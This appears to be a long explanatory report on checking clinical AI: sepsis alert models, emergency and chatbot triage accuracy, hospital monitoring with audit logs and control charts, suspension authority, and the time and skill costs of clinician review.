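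Early systems in real hospitals did worse. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the company that makes many American hospitals' electronic records, detected 33% of sepsis cases in a study of 38,455 hospital stays. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems and found it better than the first version at all four. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied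 another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Even 60% overstates the share of patients with sepsis the model catches. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at the University of Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score. The researchers left these patients out, and counting them as missed would lower the share caught there to about 42%.

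These figures count each patient once, whereas the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise several alerts for the same person. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. It reports six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction. If staff spent three minutes on each of those 25 alerts, they would spend 75 minutes for every true one.

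Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding properly when most alerts are false. Hospitals try to prevent it by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, but this can hide an important alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 because false alarms soon after admission often silenced later, correct ones. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.)

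Clinicians usually have time to check any one patient. When the second Epic model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered the first test or drug that suggested they suspected sepsis. A doctor can examine a patient well within that time, but not if they must first check 20 false alarms, so the main shortage is of clinicians' attention.

It is less clear whether the alerts save lives. In a five-hospital study of an AI system called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously infected, and either could explain the difference.

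The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule instead of AI. The rule triggered an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wards in five Saudi hospitals switched from silent to visible alerts in random order, and the trial included 60,055 patients, according to the trial appraisal site Critical Care Reviews. About 3% of patients died in hospital whether alerts were silent or visible. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran through the Covid-19 pandemic, but the benefit appeared only after adjustment.

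The trial also raises concerns about both the checking and the treatment. Doctors acknowledged alerts for 72% of the patients concerned, but an acknowledgement may be just a click, and only 14% of these patients had a lactate test, a standard blood test for sepsis, within 12 hours. Patients on wards with visible alerts also had more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause, and more of them started dialysis.

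### Ranking patients in the emergency department

An emergency nurse usually gives each new patient an urgency category within minutes, using a scale such as the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System. AI can suggest a category from the patient's symptoms, history and vital signs. The nurse sees the suggestion while the patient is still there, which makes this the easiest of the four uses to check. But the nurse can't check it against the right answer, because nobody yet knows which patients will get worse.

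Xi (2026) reports in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* that nurses who used one AI triage tool identified patients in need of critical care more accurately, and that patients moved through the department faster. But few studies measure more than accuracy. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2025 review, found only six on clinical impact.

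*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three groups of 6,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital. Complications affected 4.4% of patients whom nurses triaged with Infermedica, an AI tool, compared with 7.2% with the Emergency Severity Index and 10.3% with the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester.

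Changing how patients were ranked is unlikely to have had such a large effect. An algorithm assigned patients to the groups, but Boğa calls the study observational and warns against concluding that the AI caused the difference. The Infermedica group had more low-risk patients. Staff judged risk from vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, so that group may have been healthier on arrival. The study also left out patients with unstable vital signs, for whom a wrong ranking would be most dangerous.

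In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies and modelled how AI might change triage. Per 10,000 visits, departments might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. A department with 200 visits a day would have one or two extra false alarms daily, which seems a reasonable trade-off. But these are projections, and Ashour stresses that AI's ability to tell sicker patients from less sick ones doesn't prove that it improves outcomes.

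Irrelevant information can also affect the ranking. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real emergency records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to prioritise, then changed a single detail. Adding a stigmatising label to the record moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). A nurse would struggle to notice this, because the same label might influence the nurse too, and nobody sees how the AI would have ranked the patient without it.

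### When the patient is the only reviewer

People who seek triage advice at home may have no clinician to check it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Three doctors had agreed how urgent each case was. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

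The 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because it comes from only two illnesses. Severe asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the rest. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two tests would give 17%, but that figure also depends on which illnesses were tested.

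ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but underestimated the severity of illnesses that were still getting worse. In one asthma case, its response identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of respiratory failure but still classed the attack as moderate. An experienced clinician would probably have disagreed with that rating, but a frightened patient could easily be reassured by it.

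Its safeguards were also erratic. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk, the banner appeared in none. In borderline cases, the advice was also more likely to change when family or friends played down the symptoms.

The test used tidy written cases and made ChatGPT Health choose one of four urgency levels. In a real conversation, it might ask more questions or tell the user when to seek help sooner, and newer models may do better. But real users leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice.

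Other evidence is more favourable. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that an AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate decisions about seeking care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and no reports of serious harm due to the AI. But the studies behind those rates each covered only 126 to 877 assessments, so they could easily have missed a harm that affects one user in 1,000.

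### Can better rules replace the missing check?

If nobody can check an output in time, designers can give the system a safe default, a cautious action it takes when its assessment is uncertain. In cases where doctors would have accepted either urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health recommended the less urgent option 73% of the time. Designers could easily add a rule to recommend the more urgent one.

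A poor default does more harm when the system is often unsure. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that give a probability for each urgency level. With a 5% error margin, the best model could decide whether there was an emergency for only about half of users. Sending the other half to hospital would swamp emergency departments, so a more sensible default is to ask more questions and then offer a call with a nurse. Bontrup concludes that such models could shorten symptom assessments but should not replace existing triage software.

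A default also fails when the system is confidently wrong, as ChatGPT Health seems to have been about asthma. Fixed rules would work better in such cases. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, and software could send anyone who reports this to emergency care, regardless of the model's output.

A one-way rule, under which AI may raise a patient's urgency but never lower it, suits emergency departments fairly well. The nurse's category sets the patient's minimum urgency, so a stigmatising label could not lead the AI to rank the patient below it. The rule does not help patients whose urgency both the nurse and the AI underestimate, and nurses may become less careful if they expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

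The rule protects patients in a queue much less than it appears to. All worklist tools already follow it in a sense, since they only move scans up, yet the woman with the missed bleed still waited 18 minutes longer. A hospital could limit this harm by also setting a maximum wait, after which any scan goes to the front, flagged or not. The limit would have to be short for brain scans, and it would work only if there were enough radiologists to meet it.

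A one-way rule would stop a home chatbot from ever recommending less urgent care than the user had planned. This would prevent the most dangerous kind of reassurance, but the chatbot could no longer tell someone with a mild sore throat to stay away from the emergency department. Such advice is much of its value to a crowded health service.

The remaining option is to let the system act at once and have a clinician review the case soon afterwards. This works best when the first step is harmless. After a sepsis alert, for example, a nurse can take blood immediately and a doctor can decide about antibiotics within the hour. Software should not start the antibiotics itself, given the extra infections in SCREEN.

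Clinicians can also supervise while the AI works. Physicians watched every conversation in a study of a Google chatbot that took medical histories from 98 patients. They never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With only 98 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could be as high as 3%. Having a physician watch each conversation is reasonable in a trial but would save little physician time in ordinary use.

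Reviewing only the patients the AI flagged would reveal its false alarms but not its misses. Radiologists avoid this problem by reading the unflagged scans too, and an emergency department can avoid it by having a nurse reassess everyone in the waiting room at set intervals. A health service with its own chatbot could phone everyone who reported chest pain or trouble breathing, including those the chatbot told to wait. A consumer app with millions of users would need a very large staff to do the same.

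## Can live monitoring catch a failing system in time?

Live monitoring can catch a failure quickly if the failure changes something a hospital can count straight away, such as the number of scans the AI flags. It works much less well when the AI still flags the usual number of patients but picks the wrong ones.

### What an audit record needs to contain

Suppose a woman finds a lump 14 months after a clear mammogram, and the hospital wants to know what went wrong. To reconstruct her case, it needs a record of:

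- the input, meaning the images, the make of machine and its settings
- the software version and the threshold in force that day
- the output, including the score and any marks on the images
- the software's confidence, if it gives one
- what the radiologist saw, and whether the score appeared before or after the first reading
- the action, including any override and the reason for it
- the outcome, such as a biopsy result or the next screen

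Each item missing from the record leaves an explanation the hospital can't rule out. A score of 22 with a threshold of 23 suggests a badly placed threshold, whereas a score of 60 suggests the radiologist dismissed a correct warning. But if nobody recorded what was on the screen, the hospital can't tell whether the radiologist saw the warning.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) recommends keeping enough records to reconstruct a case without documenting everything defensively. Clinicians would record their interpretation only when the AI's output materially affected care. This saves time, but a radiologist who agrees with a false all-clear might write nothing. Software can still provide a record of such cases by automatically logging what it displayed and what the radiologist clicked.

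PACS-AI, an open-source platform installed at six Canadian institutions, does much of this. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, report that it logs the inputs, outputs, time, model version and clinician's response for every result. When a model doesn't run, the worklist shows the reason, so nobody should mistake a missing result for a normal one. Over a period of less than seven weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs failed, all because the imaging study lacked the kind of images the model needed.

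The outcome is the hardest item to obtain because it may arrive years later and from another hospital, so the rest of the record has to be kept until then. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts, the organisations that run British hospitals. The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. The team extracted one trust's data too late and could not complete two of the three analyses planned there.

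### Failures that show up without a diagnosis

Each monitoring method catches some failures and misses others:

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting runs and crashes | Software that has stopped receiving scans | Wrong answers |
| Tracking inputs | New scanners, blurred images, different patients | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Charting output rates | A bad threshold or a surge in recalls | The usual number of flags on the wrong patients |
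| Comparing several models | Doubtful answers on single cases | Errors that all the models make |
| Tracking overrides | Errors that clinicians recognise | Errors that clinicians accept |
| Re-reading random samples | Any error a second reader can see | Rare errors and invisible disease |
| Running a new system silently | A poor fit with local scans, before it affects care | Clinicians' reactions, and later drift |

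Counting how often software runs can reveal that it has failed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 tools it built for its own radiologists, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images, and people review their output, so they are less dangerous than software that makes a diagnosis. Weekly counts showed that two tools had stopped running. One stopped because someone had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. Changes to the computer systems had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate. Before formal monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

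Mayo took longer to understand a gradual failure in a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck. The tool crashed more and more often during 2024, but the running average crash rate stayed below 5% and each crash looked different. Mayo had daily alerts and weekly dashboards, but it was the annual review that traced the problem to new CT scanners whose images were too large, or whose slices were too thin, for the software. When the tool failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

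Tracking the inputs should help in such cases, because a new scanner changes the images before anyone sees a wrong answer. For the British trial, Luis and colleagues used a separate model to turn each chest X-ray into a long list of numbers describing its appearance. They reduced the list to 27 measures and calculated how far each X-ray lay from the average, allowing for correlations between the measures (a distance called Hotelling's *T*²). The platform marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual. Most of these showed an implant or had a problem such as poor positioning or an artefact.

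The platform can therefore identify unusual images, but the result doesn't show that it can detect drift. The researchers set the cut-off close to the 90th percentile of the same X-rays' scores, so it would have flagged nearly a tenth of almost any collection, even one with no problems. To detect a change, a hospital has to compare new images with a fixed reference. Cook and colleagues do this by basing their limits for scanner settings and patient characteristics on the data they used to develop each tool.

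### How a control chart works

A control chart tracks a figure over time and raises an alarm when the figure moves further than chance would explain. Luis and colleagues used a type called a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence from successive scans. They adjusted for patients' age and sex and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report a given finding.

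Suppose a breast-screening AI normally flags 4% of mammograms, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a flag double. The chart adds 0.65 points for each flagged mammogram and subtracts 0.04 for each cleared one, but never falls below zero. These points are the natural logarithms of how many times as likely each result would be if the odds had doubled. At the normal rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions, so the total stays near zero. If the AI starts flagging 12%, roughly as the Google system did in London, the total rises by about 0.044 per mammogram on average. It would pass an alarm limit of 5 after a little over 100 mammograms on average, while false alarms would occur less than once in 10,000 mammograms. A service that screens 20,000 women a year would probably be warned by the second day.

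The same chart would hardly change if the AI began missing more cancers. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the share of mammograms it flags falls only from 4.00% to 3.88%. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take about 200,000 mammograms.

In the British trial, one product's outputs shifted for three findings and the other's for one, while the rest stayed stable. Some of the four alarms may have been due to chance, because the researchers ran a separate chart for each finding, and each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The trial also used old X-rays and did not affect patients' care. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

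### AI that audits AI

Control charts can reveal a change across hundreds of patients, but a radiologist needs to know whether to trust the software's answer for a single patient. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) presents a way to judge this for software that detects bleeding in the brain. Several other models read the same head CT scan, and how closely they agree with the product indicates how much confidence the radiologist should place in its answer. The method doesn't need the correct diagnosis or access to the product's internal workings, which makers of commercial radiology software don't reveal. The researchers tested it on one FDA-cleared product and one open-source model.

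This method comes closest to a real-time check on a patient's care, because the warning can arrive while the radiologist is still looking at the scan. Its main weakness is that the models may all make the same mistake. If they all learned from similar scans, they may all miss the same faint bleed, and their agreement would then falsely reassure the radiologist. The two Mayo programs that rated every empty outline as low risk shared a fault of this kind.

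An auditing model can also drift, because a new scanner changes the images it receives as well as those received by the AI it monitors. A hospital could test for both problems by collecting scans on which the AI is known to have failed and counting how many failures the auditor catches. It would need to repeat the test after any change of scanner or software.

### What overrides and ratings reveal

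Clinicians' reactions are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians gave 638 ratings of AI results, of which 78.1% were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for missing a clinically relevant finding. Those 41 make up 6.4% of rated reports but about 1% of all reports, because clinicians rated only 14.9% of reports. Kadoury and colleagues warn that neither agreement nor disagreement gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because clinicians look more often at cases that the AI has flagged or that contain a conflict.

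A trend can be ambiguous too. In the British trial, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected AI results on old X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI held steady at about 72% at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% to 83%, according to the researchers' model. The readers there were senior trainee radiologists who fitted the sessions around on-call work, while the first trust used experienced radiographers with time set aside. The trainees may have grown too trusting, or they may have learned when the AI was right, and nobody can tell which without the correct diagnoses. No individual reader's chart crossed its control limits.

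Overrides are more informative when they cluster. If radiologists suddenly reject twice as many results from one scanner, or just after an update, someone should look at those cases that day. A slow fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because it could mean the software has improved or radiologists have stopped checking. A hospital could tell which by occasionally showing them old cases with known AI errors, as researchers did when they planted mistakes in radiotherapy plans. It would have to keep these cases out of real patients' records.

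### Re-reading samples and running in silence

If software reports some scans without a radiologist, hospitals can no longer audit those scans in the usual way, by comparing one radiologist's report with another's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI has called normal. It argues that incident reports are an inadequate substitute because people report so few problems with medical devices.

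Random samples work well for common errors but would reveal much less in breast screening, because missed cancers are rare. In a programme that screened 100,000 women a year, an AI like the one in PRAIM would clear roughly 57,000 mammograms. If the programme re-read a tenth of those, it could expect to find one missed cancer. If the AI became twice as likely to miss cancers, the programme could expect to find two, and the increase might easily be due to chance.

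The programme would probably find more by re-reading mammograms that scored just below the threshold, as long as it also re-read a smaller random sample to look for mistakes the AI made with high confidence. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue more generally for tests that need few cases with confirmed answers, because hospitals lack such cases.

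Silent running means that the AI processes current patients' scans but nobody treating them sees the results. PACS-AI requires this before a model's output reaches clinicians, and the London screening services did the same when they discovered their badly set threshold. It is also an efficient way to compare an old version with a new one. If the two disagree on 300 of 10,000 scans, experts need to review only those 300 to learn which version is better, because the other 9,700 results are the same. The experts would still not know how many of those 9,700 were wrong, and a silent test cannot show how clinicians will behave once they see the output.

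The time a silent test takes depends on the disease. One of the Montreal models estimates how well the heart pumps from X-ray video of the coronary arteries. The researchers could check its estimates within a week because all 207 patients in the test had a heart ultrasound within seven days. But the results were worse when the ultrasound came more than two days later, perhaps because some patients' hearts had changed in the meantime.

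### Why missed cancers take years to count

Suppose a breast-screening AI has had a sensitivity of 80%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one, the number of cancers it needs is approximately:

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

With six cancers per 1,000 screens, a service that screens 20,000 women a year gets these results:

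| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed | Screens needed | Time to screen them | Extra cancers missed by then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 6,000 | Under 4 months | 7 |
| 80% to 75% | 528 | 88,000 | 4.4 years | 26 |

The smaller fall is a quarter the size, but detecting it takes about 15 times as many cancers. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly and learns at once about every cancer in the women it screens.

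In practice, live monitoring has to wait for later diagnoses, since more than half of the cancers that Kelly and colleagues counted were found only after the original screen. A service might screen its 6,000 women by April and still not know for three years how many cancers the AI had missed. If radiologists also read every mammogram, they will find some of those cancers within weeks, which gives the hospital an early warning that it would not get if the AI cleared women alone.

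Treatment can also make it hard to tell whether an alert was correct. When a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops organ failure, the hospital may count a useful alert as a false one.

Checking the data more often doesn't solve the problem, and it can cause more false alarms. A hospital that tested each month's new cases separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would have at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Charts designed for repeated checking avoid this by setting a limit for the whole period. Dolin and colleagues also want hospitals to test separately for changes in the data and for a loss of accuracy, since either can happen without the other.

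Some variation in performance is normal, which makes it difficult to choose a limit. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. A hospital with tight limits might have suspended the model at 0.66 over a temporary drop.

"Real-time" therefore fairly describes monitoring of images, outputs and clinicians' actions. For missed cancers, a hospital can at best find indirect warning signs before the outcomes are known.

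### Pooling data, and what small hospitals can do

Ten services that each screen 20,000 women a year could together screen 88,000 in just over five months. A small hospital that screens 3,000 a year would need two years to detect even the fall from 80% to 60%, and 29 years to detect the fall to 75%. More money or better software would not shorten these times, because the hospital sees too few cancers.

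Pooling can also hide a local fault. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% at one of ten services of equal size, the overall figure falls only to 78%, and detecting that drop would take more than 500,000 screens. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or on one generation of device. Hospitals should therefore group the pooled data by software version and make of machine as well as by site. Twenty hospitals pooling data from their Philips machines could have found the weakness Blum and colleagues describe far sooner than any one of them alone.

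Privacy need not prevent live monitoring. In the British trial, each trust processed its own X-rays and sent only anonymous totals to the central dashboard. New results took an average of 20 seconds to appear. A central team can't investigate an alarm from totals alone, so each hospital has to keep the underlying records. In the United States, the American College of Radiology runs a monitoring programme called Assess-AI and a quality scheme for imaging departments called ARCH-AI, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*. Any such registry will be much better at finding missed cancers if hospitals send it later diagnoses as well as the AI's outputs.

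Small hospitals have less money for monitoring AI. Advisory Board (2025) cites a Black Book Research survey in which small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on governing AI, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. This is market research on 182 hospital leaders, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap in actual money must be even wider, because large systems have bigger budgets. Larger hospitals have trouble too. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports, from interviews with 16 radiologists in several countries, that a shortage of resources was a universal problem.

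### Who can switch the system off

An alarm protects patients only if someone acts on it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting the problem. Few hospitals or companies publish the triggers they use. PACS-AI tracks performance gaps between patient groups and the accuracy of the model's probabilities. If either measure goes beyond its limit, the model must pass another silent test, and the hospital rolls it back if the problem remains. Vara's screening system suspends itself when it crosses undisclosed limits.

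It can also be unclear who has the authority to act. In a 2024 survey of American hospitals that used predictive AI, 74% said more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Several groups may notice more problems than one group would. But a radiologist who sees blank results on a Saturday night needs to know whom to call or, better still, to have permission to stop using the software without calling anyone.

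Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing the work, with a senior radiologist auditing decisions, a clinical safety officer watching for drift, and a compliance officer able to require retraining. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that contracts should state which monitoring tasks belong to the maker and which to the hospital. Extending this division to suspensions, a screening service could use rules like these:

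| Trigger | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or impossible results | Any radiologist on duty | Stop using the AI for those scans |
| The flag rate crosses its control limit | The software | Return to full human reading and alert the safety officer |
| A new scanner or software version | The imaging manager | Keep the affected scans away from the AI until silent tests are complete |
| A cluster of overrides or errors in re-read cases | The clinical safety officer | Review the cases that day and suspend if the fault is real |
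| A rise in interval cancers | The screening programme and the maker | Check every site that uses the same version |

Front-line staff should be able to take quick steps, such as suspending a system, because these are easy to reverse. A needless suspension means some hours of extra reading, but a delay could expose hundreds of patients to a fault. The hospital can also suspend only part of a system. When the new scanners kept crashing Mayo's artery tool, the team stopped sending it oversized images and thin slices but kept using it for the other images.

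### How many hospitals monitor their AI

The best American figures come from the same 2024 survey, which covers predictive models built into electronic health records. Of the hospitals that used such models, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some of them after launch, including 58% that did so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know", and only about 3% reported no monitoring. The share of "don't know" answers is hardly reassuring, especially as the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT.

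Some papers use the lower figure as if it covered all monitoring. Both *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* report that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models in 2024, which appears to be the figure for all or most models. The second paper adds that most of those hospitals lacked continuous drift detection. The lack of continuous detection matters more than the difference between 58% and 79%, because a hospital that checked its sepsis model only once that year could truthfully have said that it monitored the model.

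The survey also provides little information about AI that reads scans. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 55% of American hospitals used AI to help interpret images by 2025. Of those, 73% got it entirely from sources other than their health records vendor, so monitoring built into the records system may not cover it. Makers often don't plan to monitor their tools. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

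Even hospitals that monitor their AI may measure the wrong things. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a project that monitored AI note-taking across 8,527 patient encounters. The project tracked documentation time and clinician burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

Published research on monitoring has grown from a low base. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. El Arab and colleagues searched up to February 2026 and still found little direct evidence from systems in live use, and much of what they found came from radiology.

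*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for them to continue overseeing the system after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a study can leave out a safeguard that the hospital has, and Mayo's weekly checks and annual reviews show that some hospitals do monitor systems after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so the review's choice of studies is hard to judge.

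## What checking costs clinicians: time, skill and liability

Most of the safeguards described so far give clinicians extra work, such as reading deferred cases, answering alerts or re-reading samples. This takes time away from other patients. Relying on AI may also erode the skill that checking requires, and patients may sue the clinician who signed the result.

### When checking saves time

AI saves a clinician time only if checking its output is quicker than doing the task. Suppose a task takes *d* minutes unaided and a check takes *c* minutes, and the clinician rejects a share *p* of the outputs and does those tasks from scratch. The average time with AI is *c* + *pd*, so AI saves time only if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*d*. For example, a doctor who takes ten minutes to write a discharge summary, and has to rewrite 20% of AI drafts from scratch, saves time only if checking a draft takes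 less than eight minutes on average. Skimming a draft might take one minute, but comparing every statement with a long record could easily take more than eight.

The more independent a check is, the less time it saves. In the study by Bao and colleagues, intensive care clinicians would have saved about two-thirds of their time by reviewing the agent's prediction instead of making their own. Doing both took about 35% longer than working without AI.

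Checking that the AI has missed nothing is especially slow because the radiologist has to search the whole scan, as they would without AI. The MASAI trial greatly reduced the number of readings by dropping the second reader for most women.

AI that drafts text for doctors has also saved them little or no time in two studies. At the University of California San Diego, doctors who were given AI drafts of replies to patients' messages spent about 22% longer reading and no less time replying (Tai-Seale et al., 2024). Their replies were about 18% longer, which patients may have liked. Software that writes up consultations has done a little better. In a 2025 randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one product cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with usual practice, and another made no clear difference.

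AI can also create work after the check. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called polyps while withdrawing a camera from the bowel, and AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI adds only nine seconds to the withdrawal, but doctors using it remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. Each removal takes time, and a pathologist may have to examine the tissue.

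Claims about efficiency often confuse patients' waiting time with clinicians' working time. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites reductions of up to 40% in the time to notify staff of a stroke or a clot in the lungs. Faster notification may help the patient, but the radiologist still has to read the same scan.

### Where there is no clinician to check

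Price's concern about patients who have no specialist applies most strongly in poorer countries. Health workers in remote parts of India have used software to detect malaria because there are too few microscopists, and an app called Ubenwa has helped detect oxygen deprivation in newborns in rural Nigeria.

Suppose a district takes 200 chest X-rays a day, ten of them from people with tuberculosis, and its only doctor has time to read 60. If the doctor must approve every result, they will find only about three of the ten cases, even if they read every X-ray correctly. AI that works alone and detects 80% of cases would find eight. It would also flag some people who don't have tuberculosis, but a sputum test can rule out most of those false positives. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of human readers for tuberculosis screening in people aged 15 and over.

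This comparison assumes that the AI catches 80% of cases in that district. Developers may have trained it mostly on patients from richer places, and a district without radiologists has few people who would notice if it did badly. The government could take over some of the checking by testing the software on local patients before approving it, and doctors elsewhere could audit a sample of its results. The government could also require a clinician's approval only before dangerous steps. An unnecessary sputum test does little harm, but months of unnecessary tuberculosis drugs can damage the liver.

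### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 that each centre did with it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

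The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

| Period | AI during the colonoscopy | Patients | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
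| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients in every 100.

The two groups of patients may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of all patients. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and they point out that the later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The doctors were also busier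 and may have withdrawn the camera faster, but the study has no data on withdrawal times.

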